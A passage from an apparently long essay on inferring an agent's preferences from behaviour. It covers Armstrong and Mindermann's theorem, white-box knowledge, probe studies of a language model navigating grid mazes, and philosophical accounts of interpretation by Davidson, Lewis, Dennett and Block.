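In 2019, Rohin Shah and others made an early attempt to learn how people reason instead of assuming it. They learned the planner and the reward function in two separate steps, and Skalse and Abate report that Shah's group ran into significant practical challenges. Hong and colleagues add that the method relied on demonstrations across similar tasks, and that the group had difficulty learning people's biases without prior knowledge.

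Two kinds of prior knowledge could fill the gap. One is knowing what the agent wants on some occasions. For example, Ruth's sister sends her on 40 errands and tells the neighbours that Ruth is supposed to be as quick as she can. The short street would be quickest for 20 of the errands, but Ruth never uses it. She takes the quickest route on 18 of the other 20. The neighbours infer that Ruth looks for the fastest route but doesn't know about the short street, and that she makes a mistake about one time in ten.

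Now they reconsider her walks home. When they assumed that she was noisily rational and had an accurate map, ten left turns made them almost certain that she liked the river. Under the planner they have just learned, she would turn left on most evenings even if she only wanted to be home, so the turns are now almost no evidence that she likes the river. They still don't know what she wants, but they have dropped an unjustified conclusion. To learn more, they would have to see her choose between the river and a faster lane that she knows.

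This relies on two assumptions. The first is that Ruth wanted to be quick on the errands. If she dawdled on two of them because she was enjoying the sunshine, the neighbours have recorded a preference as a mistake and will keep treating it as one. They can't discover their error from her behaviour on the errands, because it fits both explanations.

The second assumption is that she plans her walks home as she plans her errands. Watching the walks can't confirm this either, because we don't yet know what she wants on them. She could plan her errands rationally and still act against her own preferences about rivers when she walks home. Both assumptions affect which of her turns count as mistakes, so both are normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. They are also quite modest, and most of us make them about other people every day.

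The other kind of prior knowledge is that the agent is close to rational. A learner can start with a nearly rational planner and change it only as needed to fit the data. The learner makes this assumption at the start and uses it to choose between accounts that fit equally well. It can then work out many details of the planner from the data, such as which streets are missing from Ruth's map. But whether it concludes that she is trying to do well or badly by her own goals depends on where it started, as in the earlier example of a rational or anti-rational Ruth.

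*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption by letting the observed agent still be learning how to act well. It assumes either that the agent has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average shortfall compared with the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero, or that its behaviour gradually becomes noisily rational. In each setting, the paper proves guarantees for some methods of inference, or proves that no guarantee is possible.

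This requires much less knowledge of how the agent thinks at any given moment. If Ruth is new in town, takes the street all autumn and has switched to the river by spring, the observer gives her later choices more weight. But a person sinking into a bad habit could go through the same change, so the observer has to assume that Ruth was learning.

### Changing the behaviour to fit the assumption

We could try to get people to match the assumed planner, instead of fitting the planner to them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. People compared pairs of short clips of a vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1, and reaching the destination added 50.

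People might compare two clips by adding up the points scored in each, or by judging how far each falls short of the best possible driving. These methods can give opposite answers. For example, a vehicle might start 6 steps from its destination, losing 1 point per step and gaining 1 per coin and 50 on arrival. In clip A it drives 3 steps the wrong way and collects two coins, for a score of −3 + 2 = −1. In clip B it drives 3 steps the right way, for a score of −3, so A is better by 2 points. But clip A leaves the vehicle 9 steps from its destination, so its final total would be −1 − 9 + 50 = 40, compared with −3 − 3 + 50 = 44 for clip B. Judged by the driving, B is better by 4 points. With noisy choices at a sharpness of 1, a person who adds up points picks A about 88% of the time, and one who judges the driving picks it about 2% of the time. An algorithm designed for the first method will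 draw false conclusions about the value of coins if people use the second.

The researchers first taught everyone the point values, so they knew the true reward function and could check the results. Then they tried to influence how people used the point values.

Showing the relevant figure beside each clip worked for both methods of comparison. Each group had about 40 people, and the learned reward functions generally led to near-optimal driving more often. This is only a test of principle, because calculating the figures requires already knowing the reward function.

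In groups of 10, teaching people a method also changed their choices. Those who learned to judge the driving provided better data for inferring the reward. Those who learned to add up points chose the way the algorithm assumed, but the algorithm learned worse reward functions from their choices than from those of an untrained group. The researchers' explanation is that such choices contain little information about the reward. An observer with the right planner can therefore still infer the reward less accurately, if that planner's choices leave more of the reward undetermined.

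When people learned a method on one game and applied it to another, the training still shifted the choices of those who added up points. It had no clear effect on the choices of those who judged the driving, and they also found it harder to concentrate. Both groups nevertheless provided better data than untrained people.

The simplest method was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly but significantly towards adding up points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. These groups had only 9 people each. In a version with random teleportation, a question intended to encourage a third way of reasoning moved people significantly towards judging the driving instead.

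This approach still assumes a planner, but tries to make the assumption true. That is sensible when we can ask people questions, but doesn't help when we can only watch them. The approach also requires the training to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. This was a safe assumption in the experiments, because the rules fixed the points. If we trained Ruth to judge her walks by the quality of her route-finding, she might end up caring about route-finding.

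### How precise does the assumption have to be?

Someone who wants to rely on behaviour can point out that much of a planner can be tested in the ordinary way. For example, random error doesn't easily explain why Alice changes her mind near the doughnut shop, or why an agent goes back for a second key. An observer who only wants to know which option somebody likes best needs to assume only that people choose their favourite option more often than any other, which is much less than a theory of cognition.

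But that small assumption fails in the cases where a person most needs help, because a habit, a false belief or a temptation may lead to the wrong choice nearly every time. The observer then has to know which error the person is making. How precisely he must know it depends on what he assumes about the goal. A rough idea of the agent's planning is enough if the goal is one of a short list of gems. If the reward function is unrestricted, even using a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.90 can ruin the result. However well he predicts Alice's lunches, he still has to decide whether to go by what she wanted when she set out or what she wanted at the door.

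## Does looking inside the agent remove the need for assumptions?

When behaviour doesn't show which mistake someone is making, or whether she is making one at all, the natural next step is to find out how she reaches her decisions. Nobody can do this in enough detail for a person, but we can read a computer program's code. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker player to show how much this would help.

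### Alice at the poker table

Alice is playing Texas Hold'em against Bob. The cards on the table, which both players can use, are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is one of the 990 pairs he could hold, given the 45 cards she can't see. But he has been playing very confidently. She can fold, which means giving up the hand, or call, in which case the player with the better cards wins the money.

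She calls. She may want the money and have calculated that the odds favour calling. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his manner that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a lot. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. She is rational on either account, because calling serves her goal given her own estimate of Bob's cards.

Armstrong and Mindermann give two short programs that Alice might be following:

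| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | her cards and the table | Bob's behaviour |
| Calls if the estimate is | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |

The money program gets an estimate of 989/990, or about 0.999, and calls. The other program might get 0.2 (an invented figure), and it also calls. We can't choose between the two accounts from the call alone, but we can by reading the program.

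These programs have different policies. If Bob looked nervous, the program that goes by his behaviour would fold, while the money program would still call. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that with a human Alice we could probably find out what she wants by watching her in other situations, for instance when she knows Bob's cards. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong adds that we would interpret this further behaviour using assumptions we already hold about people. Without those assumptions, we couldn't rule out an Alice who wants Bob but acts in every situation like one who wants money. She would be a very odd person, but she is possible under Theorem 1, and we could identify her only by looking at her program.

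Looking inside the agent gets round the theorem, because the theorem concerns what we can infer from the policy. Two programs with the same policy may differ internally in ways that we would count as a difference in goals.

However, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading the program helps only if its names mean what they seem to mean. If we replace the names in the money program with letters, it becomes "work out q from a and b, and call if q is above 0.5". Alice wants the money if q is her chance of winning, but she wants Bob to have it if q is his.

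The value of q goes up when Alice holds good cards, but this shows that q is her estimate of her own chance of winning only if we assume that her estimates are roughly accurate. If she had the rules backwards and thought that good cards lose, her estimate of Bob's chance would go up when she held good cards, so q could be that estimate instead. The assumption is sensible, but it is about how well she reasons, and we can't learn that by reading the code. We would have the same problem with a human Alice, whose patterns of brain activity don't even come with names.

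### Three levels of knowledge

Armstrong later generalised this by distinguishing three kinds of knowledge we might have of an agent. **Black-box knowledge** is knowledge of its policy. **White-box knowledge** is knowledge of its algorithm, including which parts pass information to which others. **Structured white-box knowledge** also includes what the parts mean, so that we can label one "beliefs" and another "preferences".

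If we have complete access to an agent at one level, we can in principle learn everything at that level, for instance by running a program in every situation to get its policy. Moving up a level is harder. Many algorithms produce the same policy, because we can always add steps that do nothing. Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity works very well for choosing between these algorithms, but he doesn't think it works for choosing labels.

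Suppose an agent's algorithm consists of beliefs, preferences and an action selector. Observations go into the beliefs and the preferences, and both of these feed the action selector. If we erase the labels, we can't tell from the diagram which part was the beliefs and which was the preferences, because they have the same connections. We could also redraw the boundaries so that "beliefs" and "preferences" only pass information along and the action selector does all the computation. Armstrong points out that this version is simpler than a sensible one, because nobody has to specify where the real boundaries lie. It is almost the same as the indifferent planner, which follows the same policy whatever its reward.

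He therefore suggests adding assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like, such as that preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs. If one part of Ruth changes as soon as she sees a "road closed" sign and another stays the same for years, we would call the first a belief and the second a preference. This is reasonable and rules out swapping the labels. But an unbreakable habit of turning left also stays the same for years, so we would need a further assumption to separate habits from preferences.

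One commenter thought that simplicity could do more than this. When ice hockey teams change ends, the players skate in the opposite direction but still want to score against the other team, so the match is much easier to describe if each team's aim is treated as a separate part of the description. Armstrong replied that people find this division easy because they already understand one another's minds. He thought a system without that understanding might not, but conceded that it might and that the question was worth investigating empirically. The hockey example is good evidence that descriptions that include goals can be short, but it doesn't help determine a goal's sign.

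### A preference may not be a part

Another commenter objected to looking for a part of the agent called "preferences". A robot might have parameters a, b, c and d, and its preferences might be some function f(a, b, c, d) that only the people watching it compute. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot, but he thought they might prove to be a natural one once properly defined.

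Alice's programs support this objection. Neither contains a line or component that stores her goal. Whether she wants money or Bob depends on whether she calls above or below 0.5 and on what that number represents.

Her goal can still be real. No molecule in a kettle has a temperature, but physicists can calculate the water's temperature as a function of the motion of all its molecules, and they can get it wrong. They use that function because it predicts, among other things, which way heat will flow. We could try to justify a function for calculating preferences in the same way, by how well it predicts what agents do. But this wouldn't settle the sign either, because a function with the opposite sign could predict equally well.

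Finding a part of the agent that looks like a preference would not be enough either. The commenter noted that a program could calculate something that fits our definition of a preference, then delete it before it affected the program's behaviour.

Armstrong proposed a working definition of human preferences. We often form mental models of real or hypothetical situations and label some of the possible outcomes as better or worse. He called such a model, together with its labels, a proto-preference, and suggested combining a person's proto-preferences into their actual preferences. He acknowledged that this relied on the normative assumption that what people really want corresponds to the labels in their models.

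A critic answered that we would still have to decide which models and labels were the person's own. To play poker, for example, Alice has to imagine what Bob is thinking, and her model of him will include a label that marks his winning as good. Someone who found this label in a scan might conclude that she wants Bob to win. The critic also asked whether reflexes embody values. Armstrong thought they didn't, but that our attitudes towards our own reflexes do. He may well be right, but he didn't learn this from a scan. The critic still thought this was the most promising approach to inferring values at the time.

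### A mechanistic definition of goal-directedness

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* includes the agent's internal workings in its definition of goal-directedness. It starts with a deterministic automaton that emulates a nondeterministic one. It calls this automaton mechanistically deterministic but behaviourally nondeterministic, because its behaviour is simpler to describe as nondeterministic.

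Goal-directedness can likewise be behavioural or mechanistic. A system is behaviourally goal-directed if talking about goals helps us predict its actions, and mechanistically goal-directed if it helps us predict what we will find inside. Mechanistic goal-directedness roughly requires that the system separate into a fairly compact goal and a process that pursues it in many environments. Unlike Ngo's list, this definition doesn't require looking far ahead, because a far-sighted system and a short-sighted one might differ internally in only one number, the discount factor.

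The two definitions can give different answers about the same system. Someone who solves mazes with good rules of thumb may reach the exit as reliably as someone who searches systematically. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that systems that behave as if they have a goal will also contain one, at least if the goal is complicated enough and the environment varied enough. A commenter objected that the two maze-solvers would behave differently in some mazes, and that if they never did, their internal difference wouldn't matter. That objection was essentially Shimi's original position.

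Some evidence from biology counts against the conjecture. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard discuss a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that the brains of mice encoded their progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that mice can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. But progress has to be towards something, so we might still learn a good deal about where the mouse was heading from a scan of this activity.

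We also have to choose what the mechanistic definition counts as a goal. Suppose a scan showed that Ruth has no compact goal inside her, only many rules of thumb that together take her to the river. We could describe that same result by saying that she has no goal or that her goal is spread across the rules.

### A language model in a maze

Raghu Arghal and colleagues tried combining both kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, a text map of a square grid and told it to get from its current square, A, to the goal, G, in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to mazes without loops.

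The whole grid was visible. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of it, the model ran into walls and returned to known dead ends, and a much stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, also retraced its steps unnecessarily. In such cases it is hard to tell whether an agent isn't trying or can't do the task.

With the grid visible, the model usually took a shortest route, but less often when the grid was bigger or had more walls. Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference. The CoinRun agent, which went right whether or not the coin was there, would presumably have failed such a test.

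In another experiment, the model needed a key to open a locked door blocking its way, and it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and they treat the key as a distraction.

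That may be right, but it assumes that the model's goal was the one in its instructions. If the model had also come to value keys for their own sake, a detour to collect one would not have been a mistake. Taking the route with the key wouldn't have been a mistake under either goal, because both routes were equally short.

### Reading a map from the model's activations

Arghal and colleagues next looked for the model's beliefs about the grid. They used **probes**, small classifiers used to predict something from a network's internal activations. For each square, they gave a probe the square's coordinates and the activations from just before the model began its reasoning. The probe classified the square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or, for smaller grids, as lying outside the grid. They combined these predictions into what they call a **cognitive map**.

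A probe with one hidden layer classified about 70% of squares correctly, with a high of 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe reached only 39.1%. The better probe nearly always marked the goal's true position as the goal, but it also marked many neighbouring squares. According to the study's conference poster, only about 7% of the squares it marked as the goal in the largest grids were correct, which implies around a dozen marked squares per grid. When Arghal and colleagues took only the most probable square, it was less than two steps from the true position on average.

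If the model had a blurred picture of the grid, some of its bad moves might have been good ones given what it believed. To test this, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the model did:

| Grids | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Share of real mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
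| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Full mazes, all sizes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average across the five grid sizes, 57.9% of the model's mistakes were the best moves on its decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of its failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

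The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Out of every 1,000 moves on the largest grids, about 213 were mistakes, and the decoded map explains 128 of these. But Arghal and colleagues also report that 61.1% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, so the decoded map also makes about 131 good moves look like mistakes. Overall, it explains the model's behaviour no better than the real grid does, and clearly worse on the smallest grids.

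A wrong map will also justify some mistakes by luck. In an open area, if the goal is up and to the right, moving up and moving right are both best. A map that put the goal in a random diagonal direction would justify a given mistake half the time. In a maze with only one route, it would do so closer to a quarter or a third of the time. Arghal and colleagues don't report how many mistakes a map decoded from a different grid would have justified, so we can't tell how much of the 57.9% is due to luck.

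They attribute the decoded map's poor results to using only the most probable square, which discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. But if a move counts whenever it suits one of the candidates, adding candidates can only raise the score, and ten possible goals scattered around an agent could justify moving in any direction. The improvement could therefore come from the scoring, though it could also mean that the model was planning with a vague idea of where things were.

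### Plans, and whether the model uses them

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. It predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't work out each move from the ones before. Using activations from just before the reasoning, their best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% and about 0.1%. Using activations from after the reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time but did worse on runs of five or more. The cognitive maps also fell in accuracy after the reasoning, from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's attention from the layout of the grid to the next step.

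Random guessing is too low a baseline for the decoder, because routes often continue in the same direction. Suppose each move repeats the previous one 60% of the time (an invented figure). A decoder that detected only the first move and repeated it for the rest would get five in a row right in 0.415 × 0.6⁴, or about 5.4% of cases. So the 7.3% result might reflect a real five-step plan or little more than a direction.

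Decoding information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all the layers at once did change it, either at the squares of the grid or just before the answer. But replacing them at the squares is quite close to showing the model a different grid. Arghal and colleagues therefore leave open whether the representations they decoded cause the model's behaviour.

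Other researchers have had more success on this point. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, who examined a language model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal representation of the board affected its predictions. They also cite two 2025 studies, by Bush and colleagues and by Taufeeque and colleagues, which report forward planning in other kinds of network, including one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These findings make it more plausible that some trained networks plan. But even if we knew what a system planned to do next, we would still have to decide which of the steps it wants for their own sake.

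### What the probes take for granted

Training a probe requires correct answers, but nobody has a list of what the model believed about each grid, so Arghal and colleagues trained their probes to reproduce the actual grid. When a probe puts the goal in the wrong place, the model may be wrong about the goal's location, or the probe may have decoded the model's belief incorrectly. Checking whether the decoded map explains the model's own mistakes is a good way to distinguish these cases, so the missing comparison with mismatched maps matters.

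The choice of probe also affects what we conclude about the model. On the 11 by 11 grids, we would have attributed a far worse map to the model if we had used the linear probe instead of the other one. If we say that the model believes whatever the best available probe can extract, we may credit it with things that a powerful probe computed itself. Arghal and colleagues checked for this problem in their plan decoder by trying three sizes. If the decoder were solving the mazes itself, the largest should have been consistently the best, but it wasn't.

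The "goal" that the probes detect is the square marked G. An agent trying to avoid that square would also need to encode its location, so finding it in the activations doesn't show that the agent is trying to reach it. To infer that, we have to combine the map with the agent's moves and assume that it usually moves towards its goal. Arghal and colleagues make this assumption when they compare the agent's moves with the shortest route to G.

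Calling a bad move rational given a false belief involves a similar choice. If the model goes left when it should go right, it may have been wrong about where the goal was and planned perfectly, or known where it was and planned badly. Arghal and colleagues score moves against perfect planning on the decoded map, so they can attribute a bad move only to a false belief, never to bad planning from a true one.

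Probes still add information that behaviour can't. McGregor and colleagues showed that we can make any deterministic policy look perfectly rational if we are free to invent the agent's beliefs. A good probe removes much of that freedom. If it showed that Ruth knew the short street went through, her neighbours could drop the theory that she thinks it is a dead end. They would then only have to choose between a liking for the river and a habit.

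### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments against objective measures of goal-directedness is that there is no limit to how finely we can describe a goal. If a mouse runs towards some cheese, it may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. They also object that measures such as that of MacDermott and colleagues leave out other agents. When two mice are after the same cheese, what one should do depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it, and so on, until nobody can carry out the calculation.

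Looking inside the agent brings different problems. Two systems may pursue the same goal using different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case nothing inside it would refer to cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ran an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clusters of points. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the failure might be due to the classifiers, but argue that the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

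This conclusion seems too strong. A network's weights determine what it does, so if the two groups of networks sort points differently, their weights must differ too, and the classifiers failed to find the difference. If the groups sort points the same way, it isn't surprising that the classifiers couldn't tell them apart. Sorting points into two clusters is also a fairly weak example of having a goal. The probes in the grid experiment, which used activations rather than weights, did find information about the task.

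Their objection to another study is more convincing. Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from a network's activations. Their examples were networks trained with either sparse or dense loss functions, and they assumed that the sparse ones, which give useful feedback less often, correspond to goal-directedness. Such a classifier can learn only the distinction its designers chose, so even if it is accurate, we still have to decide whether that distinction is what we mean by having a goal.

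Rajcic and Søgaard infer that measuring goal-directedness reveals the relation between a system and our model of it, not a property of the system alone. They are right that every measure depends on a model, but this doesn't make the result arbitrary. Similarly, the unemployment rate depends on whether we count students looking for evening work as unemployed. Statisticians can still get the rate wrong after choosing a definition, and no definition will make it high in a town where everyone has a job.

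Several of their problem cases are also less serious than they suggest. To find out whether a mouse wants cheese or anything yellow, we can offer it yellow soap. Whether a mouse that wants cheese only with olives "wants cheese" is a question about words, once we know what it would eat in each case. The two mice show that a measure may be impossible to compute in practice, but that doesn't make the answer a matter of opinion. Nobody can calculate the best move in most chess positions either, yet which move is best is still a matter of fact.

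Their argument is stronger for choices that no prediction can test, such as whether to call a system good at reaching an outcome or bad at avoiding it. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if people state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are suitable.

One way to follow this advice is to change an assumption and see whether the conclusion changes. Anyone who assumes that GPT-OSS-20B is moderately competent will conclude that it was trying to reach the square marked G, whichever probe they use. Whether its detours to the useless key were mistakes depends on whether we allow its goals to include keys, and Arghal and colleagues measured nothing that settles that.

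## Do these assumptions answer to facts or to the purpose of the inference?

Ruth eats lunch in an office canteen that offers cream cake or an apple for dessert. She nearly always takes whichever is at the front of the counter. This rule is enough to predict her choice, but the manager wants to give her the dessert she prefers, and to infer which one that is, he has to assume something more.

Suppose a man tries to infer what a woman wants from the dessert she chooses. He might assume that she doesn't notice the desserts at the back. This is an empirical hypothesis about her mind, which he could test by asking her afterwards what was there. He might assume that people usually try to get what they want. It is hard to see how he could test this without relying on it, so it looks more like a rule for interpreting people. Or he might assume that the dessert she would choose on a full stomach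 matters more than the one she grabs when hungry. That is a value judgement, and someone who knew all the same facts could disagree with it. The term "normative assumption" covers both the interpretive rule and the value judgement, although they may need quite different kinds of defence.

### Hume's gap between is and ought

Armstrong and Mindermann regard Theorem 1 as an instance of a problem that the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Hume noticed that writers on morality moved from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. In their comparison, Ruth's behaviour corresponds to how things are and her reward function to how they ought to be, so we can't infer her reward function from her behaviour without an extra assumption.

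The comparison with Hume's is-ought gap is loose, because "Ruth wants cake" is a factual claim that could be true even if nobody ought to give her any. Hume's gap is between that claim and "we ought to give her cake". Inferring her desire from her choices is more like inferring an electron from a track in a cloud chamber. Physicists also need assumptions that go beyond the track, and those aren't usually called normative.

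The word "normative" fits better if the reward function is meant to be what a machine acting for Ruth ought to maximise, which is how Armstrong and Mindermann hope to use it. Someone who writes down that function has already decided which of her desires count. The planner also involves an "ought", since calling her choice a mistake implies that, by some standard, she should have chosen differently.

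When Kokotajlo compared the problem with physics, Armstrong suggested a quick test. He said that physicists with unlimited data and reasoning power could solve their problem, whereas we would still have to decide how to divide a policy into preferences and rationality. The result of this test depends on what the data include. Whether Ruth saw the apple on a particular day may make no difference to anything she would ever do, so we might not be able to learn it from unlimited data about her behaviour. But it is still a fact about her, and a brain scan might reveal it. Only questions that would remain open if we also knew everything about her brain are good candidates for Hume's is-ought problem.

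People often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake. Since Theorem 1 applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. But what people assume is itself a fact. The manager could ask a thousand customers whether someone who takes whatever is at the front is making a mistake, and he might get a clear answer. He would move from Hume's "is" to "ought" only when he decided to run the canteen according to that answer.

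### Radical interpretation and charity

Philosophers had met a similar problem decades earlier. In 1973, Donald Davidson asked how we could understand a speaker without already knowing her language or beliefs, a task he called radical interpretation. Suppose a visitor who speaks no English sits down in the canteen, and Ruth looks at the counter and says, "The cake's gone." He needs to know what she believes to work out what she means, and vice versa. If she might believe anything at all, he can't rule out that "cake" means apple.

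Davidson's solution was a principle of charity. The visitor should interpret Ruth so that she is consistent and mostly right, as far as he can judge. He assumes that she can see what is on the counter and uses that to work out what her words mean. Davidson later included desires, which he hoped to infer from which sentences a person would prefer to be true.

He thought interpreters had no alternative, because we can only make sense of an error against a background of true beliefs. Ruth might wrongly think that the cake is fresh. But if she also thought that it had never been baked, wasn't food and was alive, it would no longer be clear that her belief was about cake. So if we interpret someone as wrong about almost everything, we have probably failed to find out what her beliefs are.

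David Lewis gave his interpreter far more information. In a 1974 paper, also called "Radical Interpretation", the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including what goes on in his brain, and has to work out what Karl believes and desires and what his words mean. Lewis thought the interpreter would still need principles. One was that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, Lewis's version of charity, was that Karl should believe and desire roughly what he ought to, given the life he has led, with allowance for mistakes we would have made in his place.

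Lewis explained in 1983 that requiring people to have good reasons for their actions does not settle what they believe and want, because we can change the beliefs and desires we attribute to them so that the changes cancel out. Ruth may take the cake because she wants cake and can see that it is cake, or because she wants to eat soap and believes that it is soap. Both accounts make her perfectly rational, and we could extend the soap account to cover everything else she does. We reject it because nobody with her upbringing would have that belief or desire. This is charity about her beliefs and goals rather than her planning. McGregor and colleagues' interpreters had no such constraint and could attribute any beliefs they liked.

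Davidson and Lewis would have resisted calling charity an assumption about cognition. Davidson thought that having beliefs and desires at all involves fitting a broadly rational pattern. Lewis thought that his principles came from our ordinary theory of persons, which determines what we mean by "belief" and "desire". On either view, to say that Ruth hates cake and always plans against her own interests is to misuse the word "hates", not to offer a rival hypothesis that we have failed to rule out. The problem of the sign, which simplicity and several behavioural measures could not solve, then disappears without our having to guess how her brain works.

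This doesn't help the manager much, because charity applies to Ruth as a whole and leaves room for particular errors, so it doesn't determine whether she was wrong to take the cake on Wednesday. Davidson accepted that some questions of interpretation would have no unique answer. Lewis was more hopeful, and said that two perfect interpretations of Karl that disagreed would show that we hadn't yet found all the principles. But a principle that determined whether Ruth was wrong on Wednesday would have to include a view about eating cake. Lewis's charity already refers to what Karl *ought* to desire, so an interpreter who applies it uses some of his own values.

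### Are such patterns facts?

We can also ask whether the beliefs and desires an interpreter attributes to Ruth are facts about her. Dennett addressed this question in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns". He proposed that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anybody has noticed the pattern. He illustrated this with a picture made of 900 black and white dots, in which regular bars showed through varying amounts of speckle.

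We can do the same with 900 of Ruth's lunches. Suppose she is less regular than before, and that we know which dessert was at the front each day:

| At the front | Days | She took cake | She took an apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 720 | 648 | 72 |
| Apple | 180 | 90 | 90 |

One observer thinks Ruth chooses whatever is at the front. The exceptions to his rule are the 72 apples in the first row and the 90 cakes in the second, 162 in total. Another observer thinks Ruth likes cake. The exceptions to her rule are all the apples, and there are also 162 of them. Recording each dessert separately takes 900 bits, whereas a short rule and a list of 162 exceptions take about 610 bits, plus a little extra for the rule. By Dennett's standard both patterns are real, and both observers could make money by betting against someone who thought Ruth chose at random.

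The two observers disagree about which of Ruth's choices belong to the pattern and which are noise. The first treats the 90 apples she took from the front as typical, while the second treats them as lapses. Dennett considered such a case and held that no deeper fact would decide it. Each observer would choose a pattern on practical grounds.

A third observer could do better than the first two by noting that Ruth usually takes cake when it is at the front and otherwise might take cake or an apple. This shortens the description to a little over 500 bits. It predicts her choices better, but it doesn't help us decide whether the 90 apples were lapses.

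It is a fact that the patterns exist, but which one we should treat as Ruth's goal may depend on our purpose, at least when two do equally well.

### Block's machine

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it. He imagined programmers who write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one party responds sensibly, then store the list in a machine. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins in the same way and prints the next line. For an hour it would do as well as an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

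Nobody could build Block's machine, for the same reason that nobody will encounter Shimi's lookup table. Block replied that this doesn't matter, because he was arguing against a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a machine that is merely possible can refute such a claim.

Someone who believes in Dennett's patterns can reply that only people who understood conversation could have picked out the sensible entries for the machine's list, so the beliefs and desires behind the pattern are real but belong to the programmers. This is a good reply because it explains why the machine's remarks make sense without crediting the machine with a mind. But Block is still partly right, since we can't tell whose beliefs and desires we are dealing with unless we know how the machine works or who made it.

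Suppose a similar machine took Ruth's place in the canteen queue and chose exactly as she would. The manager could order his stock without knowing about the switch, but if he wanted to please his customers, giving the machine apples wouldn't help. Block's example is therefore strong when we care about whose wants we are satisfying, but has hardly any force when we only want to predict. Block also had to judge that looking up an answer doesn't count as thinking, which goes beyond describing the machine's insides.

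### Economics without psychology

Economists have had much the same argument about choice. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended the traditional view that economic models are about choices and that only choices can test them. On this view, a person's aversion to risk shows in their choices, and no physiological examination could measure it. As the economics blog Noahpinion (2015) points out, they didn't mind economists getting ideas for models from psychology. They objected to using psychological findings to confirm or reject a model, or to set a new standard of welfare such as happiness.

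This view rests on a dilemma. Suppose that in one model Ruth enjoys whatever catches her eye, and in another she is too rushed to look further. If the models predict different choices when she has ten minutes to spare, for instance, we can compare them by giving her ten minutes. If their predictions never differ, someone who only wants to predict her choices has no reason to care which model is true. This argument is hard to reject if prediction is the only aim and we can run the necessary tests. When data are limited, knowing her psychology may still help us predict her choices, much as knowing whether AlphaGo is searching helps us predict its moves.

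*How mindless is standard economics really?* disputes that economists work this way. It argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because it has some content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal.

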